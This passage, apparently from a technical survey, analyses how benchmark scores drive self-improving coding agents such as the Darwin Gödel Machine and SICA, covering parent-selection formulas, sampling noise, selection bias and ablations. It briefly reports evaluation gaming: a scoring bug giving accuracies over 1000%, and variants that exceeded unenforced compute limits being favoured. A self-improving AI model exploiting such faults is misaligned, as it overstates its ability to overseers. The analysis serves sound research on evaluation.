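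### An accuracy of over 1000%

The score can also be wrong. In an early version of the parity experiment, some solutions received an "accuracy" of over 1000%. The scoring code counted the matches between the predicted and true labels and divided by the number of test strings. It used NumPy, a Python library for lists and grids of numbers, and assumed that both sets of labels would have the same shape.

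The paper gives only the faulty line and the result, but NumPy's rules suggest how the error arose. If a solution returns its 20 predictions as a column and the true labels form a row, NumPy compares every prediction with every label, making 400 comparisons, and does not report an error. About half match even if the predictions are random, and dividing 200 matches by 20 strings gives 10, or 1000%.

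One such result can dominate the meta-utility. If four solutions score 0.6 and the fifth scores 10, the average is 2.48, far above what any improver could achieve with correct scoring. The loop would then favour improvers that tend to produce wrongly shaped output. Testing on new puzzles would not help, because the same faulty code would score them. The corrected version converts both sets of labels to plain lists before comparing them.

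This error was easy to spot because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A fault that raised scores from 61% to 75% would have looked like progress. A less obvious problem of this kind arose when the researchers did not strictly enforce the limits on computation. Programs that exceeded the limits scored higher, partly because of the extra computation, so the loop selected them.

### One task family and one model

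The GPT-4 runs support the claim that a few rounds of STOP produced improvers that were, on average, better than the seed at writing programs for 10-bit noisy parity. The results on new puzzles make it unlikely that this was only luck in selection, although five runs are a small sample. Performance fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the result depends on the model. The parity runs don't show whether the improvers work on other kinds of problem, but Zelikman and colleagues also tried one improver on five other tasks. The researchers did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those designed by experts.

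The task would probably be of little use with a current model, which could write the search through all 1,024 rules in its first reply. The seed improver would then score close to 100%, so a better improver could score only slightly higher.

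## Benchmark searches: how scores steer the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA

DGM and SICA score their variants on the standard coding benchmarks that STOP avoided. Both also keep their old versions, so a single bad rewrite cannot end a run as it could in STOP. But in SICA the best scorer so far writes the next version, while in DGM a higher score only improves a variant's odds of doing so.

### From score to parent

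Since DGM's archive keeps every variant that can still edit code, whatever its score, the score matters mainly when DGM chooses parents. Zhang and colleagues give each agent in the archive a weight:

$$w = \frac{\sigma\big(10(\alpha-0.5)\big)}{1+n}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solved, and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. DGM draws two parents at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, and it can pick the same agent more than once in the same draw.

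Take an archive of three agents:

| Score | Working children | $\sigma$ | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 25.5% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 68.5% |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 6.0% |

If DGM chose parents by score alone, the best agent would have a 61% chance of being picked. But DGM divides that agent's weight by five because it already has four children, so DGM is much more likely to pick the agent that scored 0.40 and has no children yet. The weakest agent still has about a 1 in 17 chance.

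Ten extra percentage points multiply an agent's weight by up to 2.7 when its score is well below 50%, but going from 80% to 90% adds only 3%, because $\sigma$ is by then close to its maximum of 1. The best agents in DGM's main runs reached 50% on SWE-bench and 38% on Polyglot, so score differences strongly affected the weights in both searches. In a longer run with better agents, the score would gradually stop mattering. DGM-Hyperagents avoids this by replacing the fixed 0.5 with the average of the three best scores in the archive. For the three agents above, that rule gives chances of about 19%, 71% and 10%.

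The formula DGM uses to choose parents does not reward an agent for having good children. A working child lowers its parent's weight by the same amount whether it scores 10% or 60%, while a broken child has no effect. An agent whose rewrites all fail therefore keeps its full weight, and DGM keeps choosing it. The formula relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at solving problems is also good at modifying its own code.

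### Staged evaluation

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the Anthropic model that powered the agents in that run. At that rate, testing one variant on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost nearly $3,000. DGM therefore tests variants in stages and spends more on those that look strong.

On SWE-bench, every new variant attempts ten tasks, and those that pass this stage attempt 50 more. A variant that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive then attempts another 140, for a total of 200. The top variants' scores are therefore more precise than the others'.

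The Polyglot evaluation has two stages, and accounts of the second differ. The main text of the DGM paper describes a 50-task subset, but its appendix lists ten initial tasks and 50 "additional" ones. The Hyperagents paper also describes 50 additional tasks. The first ten probably do not count towards the result, because the DGM paper reports scores of 14.0% and 38.0%, which are exactly 7 and 19 tasks out of 50. With 60 tasks, the nearest possible scores would be 13.3% and 38.3%. The Python version of the "dominoes" exercise is on both lists, so the two stages together use 59 different tasks.

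To pass the first stage, a variant has to solve more than 40% of the ten tasks, or at least five. If those tasks were as hard as the other 50, an agent with a 38% success rate would pass only about one time in three, and an agent with a 14% rate would pass less than one time in a hundred. The first ten are probably easier, because otherwise almost no early variant would have reached the second stage.

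### Scores, cost and the starting point

The main runs lasted 80 iterations, each producing one new variant. On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% for the seed agent to 50.0% for the best variant. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then tested the seed agent and the best variant on all 225 Polyglot tasks. The seed agent solved 32 (14.2%) and the best variant solved 69 (30.7%).

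The paper's abstract and the announcement by DGM's co-developer Sakana AI, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, both give the full-benchmark figures for Polyglot alongside the SWE-bench result. The two pairs of numbers are different kinds of evidence, because most of the 225 Polyglot tasks played no part in the search, while all the SWE-bench tasks behind the 50.0% were used for selection.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Of the 80 variants, 41 (51.3%) could still edit code. Testing those 41 on 60 tasks each would account for about $14,000 of the total, assuming each evaluation cost the estimated amount. A 60-task Polyglot evaluation cost about $5, because the tasks are shorter and the agents used o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model.

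Zhang and colleagues gave the seed agent only a command line and the crude file editor so that any improvement would be easy to see. This left a lot of room for gains that software engineers already know how to make. OpenHands, an open-source agent built by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model. The 30-point gain thus brought DGM about level with a good existing design, without people writing the changes. OpenHands also solved 53.0% of the full benchmark, which suggests that the 200 tasks are not unusually easy.

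On Polyglot, the seed agent started below Aider, but the winner scored well above it.

### How far a score can be off

Suppose an agent would solve exactly half of a very large pool of tasks. If it attempts 60 tasks drawn from that pool, it will rarely solve exactly 30, just as 60 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 30 heads. The usual size of the deviation is the standard error. For a success rate $p$ and $n$ tasks, it is

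$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 60$, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. The score falls within one standard error of the true rate about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time.

| Tasks | Standard error at 50% success | Range containing about 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 19–81% |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 36–64% |
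| 60 | 6.5 points | 37–63% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 43–57% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 46–54% |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, which is why precision is so expensive.

Ordinary sampling error cannot explain DGM's overall gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 50.0%. Even if the seed agent was scored on only 60 tasks and the winner on 200, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.3 points, and the gain is almost five times that. Differences between individual variants are much less certain, since scores of 45% and 50% on 60 tasks are only three tasks apart.

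These errors also affect which agents become parents. For an agent whose true success rate is 20%, a score one standard error too high on 60 tasks raises its selection weight by about 60%. DGM tolerates such errors fairly well because a variant that scores too low by chance is less likely to be selected but stays in the archive.

The formula assumes that tasks were sampled at random, but the first 60 SWE-bench tasks were not. It also combines variation from the choice of tasks with variation from randomness in the language model's replies. The choice of tasks matters less when comparing variants, because they all attempt the same ones.

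Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this second kind in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by running each agent ten times, unchanged, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's replies did not remove the variation. Given five attempts at each task, one agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

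Many of their set-ups had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. If tasks succeed or fail independently, that corresponds to about 4.3 points on 60 tasks and 2.4 on 200. These figures are only a rough guide because DGM used different models, but they suggest that rerunning a DGM variant on the same 60 tasks could easily change its score by four points.

### The best of many noisy scores

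The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, in DGM as in STOP. If 40 equally good variants were each scored with a random error of 4.3 points, the highest score would on average be about 9 points above their true rate.

Real variants differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much is not. Let $s$ be the spread of the variants' true success rates and $e$ the size of the random error, both as standard deviations. The measured scores then have a spread of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. Out of $K$ variants, the winner is on average $\kappa_K$ of these spreads above the mean, where $\kappa_K$ is about 1.8 for 16 variants and 2.2 for 40. A share $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of its lead is real, and the rest is luck:

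$$\text{expected overstatement} = \kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

With 40 variants and an error of 5 points, the overstatement is 10.8 points if the variants are equally good, 7.6 if their true rates have a spread of 5 points, and 4.8 if the spread is 10. The overstatement is therefore largest when the variants are nearly alike, which often happens late in a search. The formula applies to normally distributed scores and a single round of selection. DGM selects repeatedly on the same tasks, and its later variants descend from earlier winners, so the formula gives only a rough estimate for DGM.

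Hu and Tang also measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. When a loop selected on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They did not test coding agents, but DGM's 50 or 60 tasks fall between those two sizes.

The starting point also affected how much of a reported gain was real. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, an existing system for improving prompts, with 16 selection questions. It reported a gain of 38.8 points from a basic prompt on one task, of which 19.2 were real. It reported a gain of 25.0 points from an already strong prompt, of which only 1.6 were real. A simple seed agent leaves room for large real gains, so the false part makes up less of the total. A gain reported by a new DGM run that started from DGM's own best agent would deserve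 much more suspicion.

DGM's third stage on SWE-bench reduces the bias. If luck raised a variant's score by 9 points on the first 60 tasks, and its luck is average on the next 140, its combined score is only about 3 points too high. Some bias remains because the first 60 tasks still count, and because the reported result is the best among the variants that reached this stage.

Repeating the whole search doesn't remove the bias either. In three Polyglot runs, DGM's mean score was 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits individual scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. The published run therefore doesn't seem to have been unusually lucky. But each score is the highest from its own search, so all three can be too high by a similar amount.

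### From 50 Polyglot tasks to 225

Polyglot provides a direct check because the researchers tested the seed agent and the winner on tasks outside the selection set. DGM-Hyperagents used the same split, and its scores for the evolved agents are medians over five runs. The table's last column estimates performance on the 175 tasks outside the main selection set, assuming that each agent solved as many of the original 50 in the full evaluation as it had before.

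| Agent | 50 selection tasks | All 225 tasks | Other 175 tasks (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, seed | 14.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| DGM, best | 38.0% | 30.7% | 28.6% |
| DGM-Hyperagents, seed | 14.0% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| DGM-Hyperagents, best | 34.0% | 26.7% | 24.6% |

In both systems, the best agent's score drops by 7.3 points between the two sets. This looks like the expected bias from picking the top scorer, but that bias can't explain a drop in the seed agents' scores, because the seeds weren't chosen for their scores. DGM's seed scores the same on both sets, and DGM's measured gain shrinks from 24.0 points to 16.5. The DGM-Hyperagents seed drops by 5.6 points, nearly as much as its best descendant, so that system's gain shrinks only from 20.0 points to 18.3.

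For DGM-Hyperagents, most of the drop may be because the other tasks are harder. The DGM figures suggest that selection played a larger part. Both conclusions are uncertain because the standard error of a 38% score on 50 tasks is 6.9 points, about as large as the whole drop.

A third system, SIFT, which Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada built on DGM's code (*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, 2026), shows the same pattern. In one run, its best agent scored 38% on 50 Polyglot tasks and 31.1% on all 225. This does not settle whether selection bias causes the drop, because SIFT follows DGM's evaluation procedure. If all three systems used the same 50 tasks and those tasks are easier than the rest, all three would show a drop even without selection bias.

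A small experiment could help separate the causes. Running each winner several more times on the original 50 tasks would show how much of its score was luck. If the score stayed near 38%, either those tasks must be easier or the agent's changes must suit them in particular. Testing several unselected agents on both sets would then help estimate how much the sets differ in difficulty.

Even the lower numbers are a substantial improvement. DGM's winner solved more than twice as many of the 225 tasks as its seed, and an estimated almost exactly twice as many of the other 175. The full-benchmark gain of 16.5 points is a much better estimate of the search's improvement on Polyglot than the 24 points recorded during the search.

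### SICA: accuracy, cost and time in one number

SICA's best version is the one with the highest utility, and it chooses the next improvement itself after looking through the archive. Robeyns and colleagues define the utility as

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

where $p$ is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, $c$ is the cost in dollars and $t$ is the time in seconds. SICA stops an agent after 300 seconds on a problem and halves its utility for that problem.

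Solving a problem for $2 in two minutes earns $0.5 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.85$. Failing it at the same cost and speed earns 0.35. An agent that gave up immediately, at almost no cost, would earn nearly 0.5, about as much as one that solved the problem for $10 just before the time limit. In principle, then, a gain in utility could come entirely from failing faster. SICA did not develop this way, and most of its versions cost around $2 per problem.

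The main run lasted 15 iterations, cost about $7,000 and used four sets of tasks. Two sets came from public benchmarks, with 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming problems. The other two tested file editing and finding where a piece of code defines a name ("symbol location"). The table shows five of the 16 versions. The utilities are rough estimates based on the published averages, with equal weight for each benchmark and no penalty for timeouts.

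| Version | SWE-bench | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Symbol location | Cost per problem | Time per problem | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed) | 17% | 65% | 82% | 35% | $1.91 | 130 s | 0.59 |
| 12 | 44% | 64% | 91% | 38% | $1.58 | 104 s | 0.67 |
| 13 | 27% | 61% | 86% | 40% | $1.66 | 113 s | 0.63 |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | 94% | 34% | $2.20 | 117 s | 0.66 |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | 91% | 40% | $1.70 | 115 s | 0.68 |

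Robeyns and colleagues report that SICA's SWE-bench score rose from 17% to 53%. Version 14 scored the 53%, the highest of any version. By the rough estimate, however, its utility was lower than version 12's because it was slower and more expensive. SICA may therefore not have chosen version 14 to write version 15.

The 53% is also the highest of 16 scores on the same 50 tasks, so it is probably somewhat too high. An average over several versions is less sensitive to a lucky result. The first three versions averaged 16% on SWE-bench, and the last seven averaged about 45%, even with the slump in version 13. That is still a large gain, but scores on these 50 tasks also steered the run, so the gain is weaker evidence of improvement on the rest of the benchmark.

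The other benchmarks changed much less. The LiveCodeBench score fell to 54% at one point but ended six points above where it started, a gain of less than one standard error for 50 tasks. Symbol location rose from 35% to 40%. Robeyns and colleagues blame the low symbol location scores on poor data, since some of the definitions were in software that was not installed. File editing improved from 82% to 91% after SICA replaced its whole-file editor with more precise tools.

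In a separate run, the researchers used AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions. Scores barely improved. The main agent often passed the question to o3-mini, which was already so good at such problems that the scaffold had little to add. On its own, at its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, while the whole agent averaged 76% across the two. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps hindered the model.

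SICA's seed agent was far more elaborate than DGM's, with specialised sub-agents and a second model that checked its progress every 30 seconds, yet it started with a similar SWE-bench score. The five-minute limit, which Robeyns and colleagues note probably lowered the early scores, helps to explain this. They also note that much of the initial improvement came from faster editing and lower costs, so some of the rise from 17% may reflect tasks that the seed could have solved with more time. Such gains in speed would raise the score less in a normal SWE-bench evaluation.

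SICA always chooses its best version, which makes it more dependent on early luck than DGM. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, and that a poor start, such as a fixation on caching open files, often led to worse suggestions. DGM can return to a weaker variant and try something else, though the ablations are needed to test whether this explains its results.

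### Other ways to use the evaluations

Fu and colleagues designed SIFT to make the search less dependent on benchmark runs. A language model compares the code of two agents and judges which is better, without seeing the benchmark tasks or results. SIFT combines these judgements with benchmark scores to choose parents, and it can build on a new agent before that agent's tests have finished. One comparison costs about 4 cents, while a run on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs $6.

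Starting from DGM's seed agent, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark after 30 steps, and three more runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. DGM reached 30.7% after 80 steps. The comparison is slightly uneven because the Claude model that wrote DGM's changes was no longer available, so Fu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini instead. The result still suggests that DGM's expensive scores were not a very efficient way to choose parents.

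*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires stronger evidence for each change, replacing Schmidhuber's formal proof with a statistical test. The system accepts a rewrite only if the test supports an improvement. Each test uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, so if the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that does not help stays below a limit the user sets.

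That guarantee would be expensive for coding agents. By a standard rule of thumb, a test at the usual 5% error level needs roughly 1,600 attempts per agent to detect a rise from about 50% to 55% four times out of five. At DGM's SWE-bench prices, that is about $9,000 per variant. Comparing agents on the same tasks would reduce the number of attempts needed, while dividing the 5% among 40 decisions would increase it. A strict test would also reject the mediocre variants that DGM deliberately keeps.

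*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents can choose which changes to keep without testing the candidates on downstream tasks. The paper calls the usual method "evaluate-and-select" and warns that repeated optimisation against a fixed set of tasks may favour changes that suit only that benchmark. If agents could choose well without benchmark scores, researchers could hold out the whole benchmark for the final measurement.

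## Ablations and logs: better self-editing or better selection?

DGM's best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The agents may have become better at editing agents, so that later rewrites were better than earlier ones. Or the rewrites may have varied in quality throughout, with DGM building on the ones that happened to score well. The curve of best scores would look the same in both cases, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by disabling parts of the system and examining its logs edit by edit.

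### Switching off one part at a time

An ablation is a rerun with one part of a system removed or frozen. If the result gets worse, the missing part was probably contributing something. Zhang and colleagues compared the full DGM with three reduced versions:

| Version | Who makes the edit | Which agent becomes the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The parent itself | Any agent in the archive, with odds based on score and number of children | 50.0% | 38.0% |
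| Fixed editor | The seed agent, every time | As in the full DGM | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always the best parent | The parent itself | The highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The parent itself | The latest agent that can still edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fixed-editor ablation is the most direct test of self-editing. If an agent in the full system has acquired a tool for changing single lines, it uses that tool to write its own successor. In the ablation, the seed agent writes the successor with its crude whole-file tool, so the better tool helps only on benchmark tasks.

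With a fixed editor, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, about 60% of the full system's gain. Most of the improvement in these runs therefore did not require the editor to improve.

Removing the archive lowered performance far more, but that ablation also removes selection by score. Every working variant replaces its parent, even if it scores lower, and the run can't return to old versions. The version that always picks the best parent helps separate the two effects, because it selects by score but never goes back to a weaker agent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. Selection by score therefore seems to account for much of the difference, and the freedom to build on weaker agents for perhaps another ten points.

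These results come from very few runs. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs for only one of the table's eight figures, the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A ten-point gap would be convincing if every version varied as little as those three runs, but three runs are too few to estimate variation well. The usual 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 1.2 to 14 points.

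The versions also had the same number of attempts but different budgets. On SWE-bench, the fixed-editor and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each, less than half as much as the full run. The full run cost more partly because more of its variants worked, so more were tested.

### Were the edits aimed at the failures?

Ablations compare only the end results of runs. Zhang and colleagues also released DGM's logs, which let readers examine single edits. Before most edits, o1 reads the record of a task that the parent failed. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) uses the logs to test whether the edit then helps with that task in particular, as the whole procedure seems to require.

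Take a parent that fails 40 tasks. After o1 has read about one of them, the parent produces a child that solves 5 of the 40. If the record influenced the edit in a useful way, the task it came from should be among those five more often than luck would put it there. Rong He calls this directedness, and defines it for a single edit as

$$d = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(\mathcal{F}\setminus\{e\})$$

where $e$ is the failure that o1 read about and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all the parent's failures. $Y$ is 1 for a task that the child solves and 0 for a task that it fails, and the bar stands for an average. In the example, $d$ is $1 - 4/39 \approx 0.90$ if the child repaired the failure shown, and $0 - 5/39 \approx -0.13$ if it didn't. If the record makes no difference, these values average out to zero over many edits.

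The test is fair because DGM draws the failure at random. If DGM had chosen the tasks that the parent came closest to solving, a high repair rate might only mean that those tasks were easy. If the edit doesn't depend on what o1 read, drawing the task beforehand is equivalent to drawing it after the child is finished. The chance of drawing a repaired task is then the share of failures that the child repaired, here 5 in 40. Adding up these shares over all edits gives the number of hits expected by chance, without an estimate of each task's difficulty. Rong He took the idea from a 1943 experiment by Luria and Delbrück, who asked whether bacteria mutate in response to the virus that attacks them.

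An edit could count only if its child worked and had attempted the task in question. That left 145 edits from six runs:

| Run | Edits | Repaired the failure shown | Expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full DGM | 23 | 0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench, fixed editor | 15 | 2 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench, no archive | 19 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Polyglot, full DGM | 53 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Polyglot, fixed editor | 16 | 1 | 1.8 |
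| Polyglot, no archive | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |
| All runs | 145 | 12 | 16.4 |

Children solved the failure shown 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failures 11.6% of the time. The difference of −3.3 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.0, so there is no sign that reading about a failure made its repair more or less likely. Rong He estimates that the test had about a 90% chance of detecting a real advantage of 8 points.

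Ordinary significance tests are hard to apply to data like these, because each result affects which agents become parents later. The main test therefore works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each result, bets that the child will have repaired the failure shown. If the record makes no difference, the odds are fair whatever has happened before, so the gambler cannot expect to get richer and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Over DGM's 145 edits, the gambler's dollar fell to 15 cents.

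The edits weren't aimed at broader targets either, such as better handling of Rust after a failed Rust exercise. Child agents were hardly better at the language of the failure shown than expected by chance, and the same was true of software projects on SWE-bench.

A lack of directedness is plausible because the prompt tells o1 to propose something general, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures from two projects all led to the same proposal, an editing tool that can change a range of lines. Such a tool might help equally with every failure, in which case directedness would be zero but the edit would still be valuable.

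Work on prompts also provides a precedent. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave deliberately wrong answers to programs that improve prompts by learning from mistakes. On three sets of questions, they found no significant loss of accuracy compared with using the right answers. They think such programs mostly add general advice about format and method, which does not depend on any particular answer.

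An agent that revises itself after attempting a task may still do worse on that task later. In *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three self-revising methods played six games and replayed some of the earlier levels. The average score was lower on the replays than on the first attempts in 8 of the 18 method-game combinations.

### What the average edit did

If DGM's edits were generally useful, children should outscore their parents on average. Rong He compared each child with its parent on the tasks both had attempted. In the full SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Over 39 edits, the score rose by a mean of 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

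The standard error of that mean is about 1.2 points, so the average edit may have had no effect. If it did help, 1.1 points per edit would add up to 11 points over ten generations. In the other two runs, the mean was −0.7 points over 24 edits with the fixed editor and +0.1 over 25 edits without the archive. These means are too uncertain to show that self-editing agents wrote better changes. Within the full run, edits written by better parent agents did not produce larger gains.

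The no-archive run sets a tighter limit because every working edit took effect, good or bad. Its highest score in the logs was 23.3%. If the average edit had added more than about half a point, the run would very probably have scored higher.

The logs also contain a small test of whether better instructions would help. In some SWE-bench rounds, DGM skips the diagnosis and assigns a goal that its designers wrote, such as reducing the number of tasks that end without a patch. Edits with these goals changed the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for edits based on o1's own diagnoses.

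### A simulation with edits that average zero

Selection alone might have raised the score by 30 points, even if the average edit had no effect. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks and has three working children. One edit lowers the score by 6 points, one leaves it unchanged and one raises it by 6. The average change is zero, but the child at 26% is now more likely to become a parent. Five such gains in a row would bring the score to 50%.

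Rong He simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times on this principle. In the simulation of the full system, the true effects of edits had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which shrank as agents approached a perfect score. The 6.4 figure comes from the logs, where measured changes had a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Changes in the no-archive run, where scores hardly moved, suggest that test noise had a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points. Removing that noise leaves $\sqrt{7.2^2 - 3.3^2} \approx 6.4$. Simulated edits produced broken agents as often as real edits did, and the simulation followed DGM's rules for choosing parents and filling the archive.

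| SWE-bench run | Best score observed | Median best score in the simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

So selection among edits that don't help on average would have been enough to produce all three results. Such gains can still be real, because a helpful edit stays in the code and passes to later generations, while most harmful ones die out. In the logs, about two-thirds of a score difference between parents reappeared in their children, which would not happen if the differences were only luck. DGM's gain on Polyglot tasks outside the selection set is further evidence of real improvement.

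The simulation doesn't show that selection was the cause. Its spread and failure rates come from the runs it reproduces, so the match is not an independent prediction. A range of 37% to 65% would also fit almost any successful run, and a simulation in which edits helped slightly might fit just as well. If DGM's scores varied between repeated runs as much as those Bjarnason and colleagues measured in other agents, they would contain more noise than estimated. The real spread would then be nearer 4 points than 6.4, and there would have been smaller real differences between agents to select from.

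Even so, the simulation makes the ablation table harder to interpret. In the simulation, the full system and the fixed editor both make edits whose effects average zero and have nearly the same spread. Their median results still differ by 7 points, mostly because more of the full system's edits produce working agents. The ranges also overlap so much that, by a rough calculation, the fixed editor would score higher in more than a quarter of single-run comparisons. The real 11-point gap could easily have arisen without any difference in the quality of the edits.

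DGM's ablations don't include the simple control of requesting many independent rewrites of the seed and keeping the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared this kind of baseline with ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system that evolves programs. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A version that showed the model a random choice of earlier programs did so on six. In designing scaffolds for competition mathematics, independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve performed about equally well. Both lost to a hand-written scaffold that samples several answers to the same question and takes the most common one, because noisy tests had led the searches to pick mediocre designs. These systems did not edit themselves, so the result doesn't carry over directly to DGM, but it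 shows how well plain sampling and selection can do.

### Self-editing agents broke less often

The logs contain one clear result in favour of self-editing. In the full SWE-bench run, Rong He found that 49% of attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the seed agent did the editing. The DGM paper reports almost the same figures, 51.3% and 32.5%.

The self-editing agents and the fixed editor had nearly equal success rates in the first half of each run, at 43% and 42%. In the second half, the self-editing agents succeeded in 55% of attempts and the fixed editor in 23%. On Polyglot, the overall rates were further apart, at 75% and 23%. The fixed editor was less likely to succeed when the agent it was editing was better.

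A likely reason is that the seed agent's whole-file editor becomes a greater handicap as agents gain features and their files grow. If so, the better editing tools did improve the agents' ability to modify themselves, as Zhang and colleagues had hoped, by helping them make changes without breaking anything. The logs show no matching improvement in deciding what to change.

The two explanations for DGM's rising score are compatible, because more working variants give selection more chances to find a good one. But this benefit is limited. If 43% of new agents work at the start, an editor that never broke anything would produce only about 2.3 times as many working agents. The evidence also comes from one run of each version on each benchmark, although the difference in trend is large enough that luck is unlikely to explain it.

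### Fixed and evolving editors in later systems

Zhang and colleagues repeated two of the ablations for DGM-Hyperagents on two kinds of task, predicting whether conferences accepted research papers and designing reward functions for training a simulated robot. They ran each version five times. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
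|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

This is better evidence for self-editing than the DGM ablations, because the difference held up over repeated runs. The intervals for the full system and the fixed meta agent don't overlap in either domain.

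The paper-review gap is probably smaller than it looks. The seed scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and a run that never corrected the format stayed at zero however good its judgements were. The fixed meta agent usually failed to correct it. On robot rewards, where the seed could already score a little, the fixed meta agent achieved about half of the full system's gain.

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removed selection entirely to test whether agents would still improve. It started from an agent based on DGM's seed and let it rewrite itself for ten generations without any benchmark tasks or scores. The agent saw only the records of earlier rewriting sessions. *SelfSearch* ran two lines of descent in parallel and tested the last agent in each, whatever its quality. With two pairs of 2026 models and three benchmarks, the average score of the two final agents beat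 the seed's in all six settings, by between 1 and 7 points.

Those gains cannot come from selection. They are somewhere between 0.1 and 0.7 points per generation, and gains of about that size could have gone unnoticed in DGM's no-archive run. Stronger models may also need less trial and error. One lineage added exact-text replacement and viewing of line ranges in its first two generations, while DGM had to find these tools with the help of benchmark scores.

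Yang and colleagues also tested a fixed editor, where the seed agent made every change. This lowered the average score on 120 SWE-bench tasks by 1.7 points with the GPT models and 2.9 points with the DeepSeek models. Those gaps are only about 2 and 3.5 tasks, so they could easily be noise. In one of the four lines of descent, the fixed editor did slightly better.

*Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that revises its own improvement procedure and then uses it to write "skills", reusable instructions for particular kinds of task. Agents passed 60.7% of test tasks with the revised procedure, against 55.9% with the original. This self-improvement consisted largely of better selection, since the paper attributes the largest gains to a stricter rule for accepting changes. The revised procedure counts a fault as fixed only when a trial run makes progress on it, whereas the original only required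 the new instructions to mention it.

### When fixing one failure helps with others

No one can tell from DGM's logs why edits helped or harmed, because the true cause of each failure is unknown. Rong He therefore also ran controlled experiments with small open models. In the first, Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of instructions. The model then received one of its failures, chosen at random, along with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions.

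These edits were clearly directed, since they repaired the question shown 52% of the time and the other failures 27% of the time. But the overall score fell by 19 points on average, because the new instructions also spoiled 31% of the answers that had been right. Most of the spoiled answers failed on length or format rather than substance. The model ran out of space, used a format the scoring program did not accept, or left out the final answer line, often after rewriting the instruction that controlled length and format.

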